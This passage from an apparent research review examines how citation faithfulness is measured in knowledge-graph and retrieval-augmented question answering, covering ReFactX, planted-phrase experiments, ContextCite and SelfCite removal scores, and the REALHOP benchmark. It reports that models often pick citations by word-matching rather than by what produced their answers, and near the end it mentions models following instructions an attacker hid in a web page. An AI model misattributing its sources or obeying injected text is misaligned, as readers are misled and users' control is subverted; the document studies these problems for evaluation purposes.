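However, many real paths still led to wrong answers. Without the second model, the Llama model's answers had an average precision of only 58.0 on WebQSP, although every answer came with a path from Freebase. The second model raised precision to 80.0, but it wasn't restricted to facts in the graph and didn't have to identify which of the ten paths justified its answer. The Llama model had also learned from the shortest paths between question and answer entities, which can be the wrong ones, as the example of Gregory the Illuminator showed.

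*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) applied constrained generation to more than 800 million Wikidata facts. The model reasons in ordinary text and gives a command when it needs a fact. The software then restricts the model's output to existing facts until it has written a complete one. Asked when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first generates the fact that Danny Boyle directed the film, then the one with his date of birth. If it can't find enough facts, it should reply that it doesn't know.

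They compared this method with the same models answering from memory, on 200 questions from Mintaka and 200 from WebQSP. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, the percentage of all questions answered correctly, followed by precision, the percentage of answers given that were correct.

| Model | Mintaka, from memory | Mintaka, ReFactX | WebQSP, from memory | WebQSP, ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
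| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 91.8 | 80.5 / 82.1 | 63.5 / 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.0 / 81.2 | 55.5 / 82.8 | 73.0 / 73.7 | 65.5 / 84.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 75.0 / 76.9 | 51.0 / 88.7 | 73.0 / 75.3 | 61.0 / 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.0 / 65.7 | 39.5 / 78.2 | 64.0 / 66.7 | 55.5 / 78.7 |

With ReFactX, every model was more precise but answered fewer questions correctly. Llama answered about 122 of the 200 Mintaka questions, compared with about 196 from memory. Its precision may have risen because it answered mainly the easier questions, not because the facts improved its answers. Llama got 164 questions right from memory, so those could have included all of the 122 it answered with ReFactX.

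The facts did help on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions come partly from Wikidata. Llama's accuracy there rose from 56.5% to 81.0%. The models seem to have known fewer of the answers, and the questions fit the graph better.

ReFactX had difficulty with questions about counts and extremes. On Mintaka, Llama correctly answered 55.0% of count questions and 14.3% of superlative questions, though the sample had only about 20 of each. To count Boyle's films, the model would have to generate a fact for each one and stop only when the list was complete. It also writes each fact from left to right, so it can use a triple to get from *Slumdog Millionaire* to its director, Boyle, but not from Boyle to the film.

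The results measure only answers. Pozzi and colleagues don't report how often the generated facts were sufficient to support them.

### Scoring the evidence that systems find

Even in 2026, it is hard to find work that scores cited triples against WebQSP's recorded queries. *Clearing the FoG* comes close by measuring the share of supporting triples that a system retrieves, both for the Wikidata version of WebQSP's questions and for GTSQA.

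| System | WebQSP questions on Wikidata, correct answers | Supporting triples retrieved | GTSQA, correct answers | Supporting triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 71.9% | 69.9% | 39.3% | 25.4% |
| ToG | 72.8% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| KG-R1 | 73.0% | 74.5% | 47.7% | 54.1% |
| FoG | 76.9% | 78.3% | 50.5% | 58.6% |

On GTSQA, PoG answered 39.3% of the questions correctly, but its retrieved facts included the right answer for only 35.7% of the questions. At least 9% of its correct answers must therefore have come from somewhere other than the graph.

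In training, FoG received a reward the first time it retrieved each supporting triple. Without this reward, the same model retrieved 72.9% of the supporting triples for the WebQSP questions and 51.4% for GTSQA. It also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so looking for complete evidence didn't reduce accuracy.

These scores measure retrieval rather than citation. A system loses nothing for retrieving irrelevant triples, and it doesn't have to say which ones support its answer.

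For the WebQSP questions, the researchers found gold triples by searching for paths between the question and answer entities and used a language model to select the valid ones, rather than deriving the triples from the recorded queries. This excluded some misleading paths. One linked both Justin Bieber and the city of Waterloo to Canada, which doesn't show that he grew up in Waterloo. Another linked politicians to the office of prime minister of Pakistan without showing who held it in 1999. On a sample of 200 paths, the model agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

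This method allows more than one good path but combines the triples from all accepted paths into one gold set. If two paths don't overlap and each justifies the answer, a system that finds only one can lose points despite having enough evidence.

### Why graph and passage scores are not comparable

A citation score depends on how many items the evidence contains. The full answer to the *Family Guy* question requires eight triples, but one paragraph could name both actors and their role. A model that cited only the two triples naming the actors would have a recall of 0.25, while one that cited the paragraph could have a recall of 1.

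A system limited to a graph can't cite a fact that nobody has entered, even if many web pages report it. ReFactX's instructions let the model assume that an event didn't happen if it finds no proof that it did. If the relevant fact is missing from Wikidata, the model could wrongly answer "no" to Mintaka's question about whether Lady Gaga made a song with Ariana Grande, and it would have no triple to cite for that answer.

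Scores also depend on the version of the graph. WebQSP's answers date from August 2015, whereas ReFactX used a copy of Wikidata from December 2024, so a current fact can count as wrong. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) addresses this on QALD-10, another set of questions for Wikidata, by reporting one score against the released answers and another against the answers that the recorded query returns from the live graph, so a change in the graph need not count as a system error.

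Even two systems that use knowledge graphs may face very different search tasks. Graph-Constrained Reasoning starts with the question's entities already linked to Freebase and considers paths of up to two hops, the most that any WebQSP question needs. ReFactX has to generate the right entity's name and choose among hundreds of millions of facts. Its task is closer to searching all of Wikipedia, while Graph-Constrained Reasoning's is closer to choosing from MuSiQue's 20 supplied paragraphs.

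Researchers could isolate the effect of the citation format by giving one model the same facts as triples and as sentences, then scoring both versions by which facts the model cites. CAQA already converts Freebase triples into text, so much of the material for this test exists.

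## Does a correct citation show that the model used the source?

When a model correctly cites a document or a triple for the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it may have taken the fact from that source or from its training. The citation gets the same score either way, whether researchers compare it with gold evidence or use an entailment judge, because both methods assess only the finished answer and its citations.

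### How much models remember

Most of the facts in the six benchmarks appear in Wikipedia, Freebase or Wikidata, which are common training material. The questions have also been public for years, with release dates from 2016 (WebQSP) to 2022 (Mintaka). A closed-book test can show that a model can answer a question without being given a source, but not whether it learned the fact from an encyclopedia or from a copy of the benchmark.

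Models can answer many of the benchmark questions correctly without a source. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), five models did so for roughly 35% of Natural Questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports 67% for HotpotQA when a model had to give its best guess. GPT-5-mini did even better on Mintaka.

A model may still use the source when it already knows the answer, though. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) gave two models false text about questions they had answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. A high closed-book score therefore shows only that a model could have answered without the source.

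Some researchers remove the questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them without seeing the case files. A newer model may answer more of the questions from memory, so researchers would have to repeat this check.

Other papers keep all the questions and report how much the sources improve accuracy. *MemOnce* (2026) tested a system that stores long texts in compressed form. On 500 HotpotQA questions, its 4-billion-parameter model answered 59.4% correctly, 39.8 percentage points more than without the stored text. This is good evidence that the text mattered overall, but it doesn't show which answers depended on it.

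### Planting the answer's words in another document

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped cause it. Adding irrelevant text to another document therefore shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Natural Questions with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations.

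The model answered each question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and ran the model again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took that as a sign that it was matching words.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the second case. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes the result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful.

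In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and three search agents trained from it. In one example, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

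On Natural Questions, Qwen cited a relevant but previously uncited passage for 52 of 371 statements (14.0%) after the change. It would have made none of these citations without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that it didn't cite for that statement.

Such a control matters most for passages that the model has already cited for another sentence. Qwen cited these passages somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 with them, so counting all 58 as unfaithful citations would overstate the rate. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted statement, they found them in nine of the 69 cases. Wallat and colleagues report no such control, so we can't tell how much of their 55% the planted words caused.

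The gap between 57% and 14.0% for relevant, uncited passages is harder to explain. Wallat and colleagues seem to have counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, which were 63% to 70% of all answers. Counting every answer would lower the 57%, but only to about 36% at the lowest. For random documents, the two experiments agree closely, at 12% and 10.8%. The gap for relevant passages may come from the models or from how the researchers chose the phrases, but neither experiment tested this.

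The three search agents, which were trained with rewards for correct answers, had rates between 12.8% and 14.7% on Natural Questions, close to Qwen's 14.0%. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so this training did not greatly improve how the agents chose which supplied passages to cite.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can redirect a citation, but neither shows that the answer came from memory. Qwen may have taken the name from the article on Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains part of the statement, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it for that reason. They didn't check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

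van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran simple questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start or stop citing. When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for the capital of Uganda, the match between the two mentions of "Uganda" had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

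This suggests that the process that determines whether the model cites a source is partly separate from the one that produces the answer. But the detailed analysis covers only one small model and single-fact questions. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same model cited exactly the required documents only 0.1% of the time, or 2.4% after the researchers strengthened the parts they had identified. We therefore can't assume that stronger models cite multi-hop evidence in the same way.

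### Removing a source

Another approach is to take a source away instead of adding words to one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method based on the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. For a single source, the test works like this:

1. The model answers with all the documents, and the researchers record the probability of that exact answer.
2. They delete one source and calculate the probability of the same answer again.
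3. They compare the change with the citation. A large fall suggests that the source contributed, so the model should have cited it. If deleting a cited source changes nothing, the citation may not reflect what the model used.

Deleting each sentence in turn is slow when the text is long. ContextCite instead deletes about half of the sentences at random and repeats this 32 times or more. It then fits a linear model that scores each sentence by its effect on the answer.

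One HotpotQA question asks which artist worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. Llama 3 70B answered Steven Wilson. The removal test gave the highest scores to sentences about the album and about his work with the band, the two facts needed to answer the question.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this idea into a score for a set of citations. Let C be all the text the model received, E the sentences it cited, and r the statement. Then:

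- drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)
- total = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited text to make the statement. The hold is close to zero or positive if the cited text is enough on its own.

The question about the coup in the capital of the Congo has the answer "28 March 2004". Suppose the model gives this answer a probability of 0.80 when it has all the documents. All the probabilities in the table are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

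| Documents cited | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Drop | Hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.77 | −0.69 | 2.08 |
| Capital and coup | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.69 |

Citing only the report of the coup produces a large drop, because the date appears nowhere else. But that report doesn't identify Kinshasa as the capital, so the model gives the answer a lower probability with that report alone, and the hold is negative. Citing both documents gives a higher total. Complete evidence can therefore score higher even if no one has labeled the gold documents.

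### When removal is misleading

Suppose a second report also gives the date of the coup. If the researchers delete either report, the model can still get the date from the other, and the probability stays at 0.80. The measured drop is therefore zero for each report, even though the model may have used one or both. Deleting both together would reveal the effect, but the researchers would first have to know that both give the date. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite's linear scores to become unreliable in such cases.

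A remembered fact has the same effect as a duplicate. If the model knows the date from training, removing the report might lower the probability by only 5%, from 0.80 to 0.76. The model may still have read the date in the report when it was there. Removal tests whether the model needed a source, which is not quite the same as whether it used the source.

A model can also rely on its own earlier sentences instead of a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Once the model has written the birth year, it can work out the age without the source. Similarly, once a model has written that Kinshasa is the capital, it can find the coup without the document about the capital. Testing only the sentence with the date would then miss evidence for an earlier hop.

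A large drop is therefore stronger evidence that a model used a source than a small drop is evidence that it didn't. Even a large drop isn't conclusive, though, because deleting a sentence can change what a pronoun in the next one refers to.

### Training on the removal score

SelfCite uses the score to improve a model's citations. The model writes an answer and up to ten possible sets of citations for each statement, and SelfCite keeps the set with the highest total score. Chuang and colleagues also used 2,000 document-question pairs to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones.

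The test used LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents that includes HotpotQA. The starting model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite.

| Version | Average citation F1 | HotpotQA citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.8 | 64.1 |
| Choosing the best of up to ten sets | 77.5 | 68.8 |
| Training on the chosen citations | 77.9 | 71.5 |
| Training, then choosing the best set | 79.1 | 71.1 |

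Training left the correctness of the answers almost unchanged. The table shows that the sentences a model needs often support its answer. We can't tell from it whether the citations also became more faithful, because GPT-4o scored them by whether they supported the statements.

The match is weaker for multi-hop questions. On the same benchmark, ContextCite had a citation F1 of 81.8 on questions about a single document but 49.2 on HotpotQA, even with 256 rounds of deletion. Chuang and colleagues think SelfCite does better mainly because it chooses among citations a model already proposed, while ContextCite must score every sentence from scratch. ContextCite could also miss part of the evidence in HotpotQA because the model remembers some of the facts.

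*Reading Citations from Attention* derives citations from the model's attention instead of asking the model to write them. It finds one internal component whose attention tends to fall on supporting sentences, then cites the sentences this component attends to while the model writes its answer. Its citation F1 on LongBench-Cite was between 82.7 and 86.4, but this score again measures whether the cited sentences support the answer, not whether the model used them. Attention does not reliably show what caused an answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged attention over all of a model's components, it predicted the effects of removing source text nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B, but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

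### MuSiQue with invented entities

These tests are easier to interpret when they ask about things no model can remember. Buchmann and Gurevych used fictional texts in CiteControl for this reason. For REALHOP, Tao and colleagues rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model should be unable to answer from memory or skip a hop.

They replaced the people, places and works in each question with invented ones, and added sentences about the invented ones to the original passages. They also split some facts into two parts that a reader has to combine, and added competing chains of evidence that lead to wrong answers.

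In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript on display at Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote another on display at West Museum. To say where the son's manuscript is on display, a model has to find out which manuscript the son wrote. It can't just look for a museum, because the example mentions two.

Tao and colleagues fixed the set of questions before repeating their removal test on it. They averaged the results within each question first, so that questions with more hops didn't count for more.

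| Model | Removals that made a correct answer wrong, original MuSiQue | Same measure, REALHOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.9% | about 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.2% | about 94% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 28.2% | about 95% |

The three models' average rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Removing a similar amount of background text left about nine in ten correct answers unchanged, so the models were not just reacting to shorter passages.

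Rebuilding the questions also made them harder. With all the evidence present, the three models answered 86.1% to 88.7% of the original questions correctly, compared with 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt ones. About two-thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing chain. Older models did much worse; GPT-4o, for example, fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on 353 of the questions.

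A smaller test on 73 questions helps separate memory from shortcuts in the text. It added the changes in stages:

| Version of the questions | Average accuracy | Removals that made a correct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented entities and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with all the competing chains | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Accuracy hardly fell when fictional entities replaced the real ones, so the models could answer from the passages even if they had relied partly on memory with the real names. But they still answered correctly after about 42% of removals of gold evidence. They could not have memorized the invented answers, so they must have used clues in the remaining text. Most of these shortcuts stopped working once competing chains were added. Inventing names is therefore not enough on its own to make every piece of gold evidence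 necessary.

Two people checked a random sample of 100 rebuilt questions without seeing any model's answers. They judged whether the evidence supported the recorded answer and whether the competing sentences failed to support it. They agreed on 95 questions, and a third person settled the other five. They accepted 98 questions and rejected two, each of which had a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing. Given the sample size, the true share of sound questions is probably between about 93% and 99%.

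REALHOP scores only the answers, so it doesn't test citations. A model that answers one of these questions correctly very probably needed the gold passages, but it could still choose its citations by matching names. Tao and colleagues also note that removal doesn't show how a model processed the evidence internally, and that questions about invented entities don't represent the full range of questions people ask. The rebuilt questions would still be a good basis for a citation test, because a missing citation would usually mean that the model had failed to cite a passage it needed.

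### Does the reader need to know?

Whether the model used the source may not matter to someone who only wants to check an answer. A doctor may remember the correct dose of a drug and still look it up before writing it down. Already knowing the dose doesn't make the reference less useful. Similarly, the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues measures whether a source supports a statement, not how the writer came to make it.

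This is a good argument when a reader can open the source and understand it. Gold evidence and support scores then measure what matters to the reader, and a citation that a model added after answering can be as useful as any other. A source that caused an answer without supporting it would not help this reader.

Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where documents can be too complex for readers to check easily. Readers may then trust an answer because it has citations. If a model chooses citations by matching words, some will point to passages that mention the answer without supporting it, as the document about Berlin's nightlife does. But those citations are also incorrect, so a careful check of support would catch them even if no one knew what the model used.

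How the model reached its answer matters more when the sources may change. Suppose a company's policy gives customers 30 days to return a product. An assistant that reads the policy and one that relies on memory can both answer correctly and cite the policy, so both can get a perfect citation score. If the company then shortens the period to 14 days, the first assistant will give the new answer, but the second may still say 30 days.

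Knowing which text the model used also helps explain why an answer went wrong. The model may have misread a passage or followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. That text may not support the answer, so looking for support could miss it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

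Finally, a company may want to use a model on private documents that the model has never seen. The model can't rely on remembered answers there, so good citations for familiar Wikipedia facts may not predict how well it will do. A test with invented entities is more informative for this purpose, but the company would still have to try the model on its own documents.
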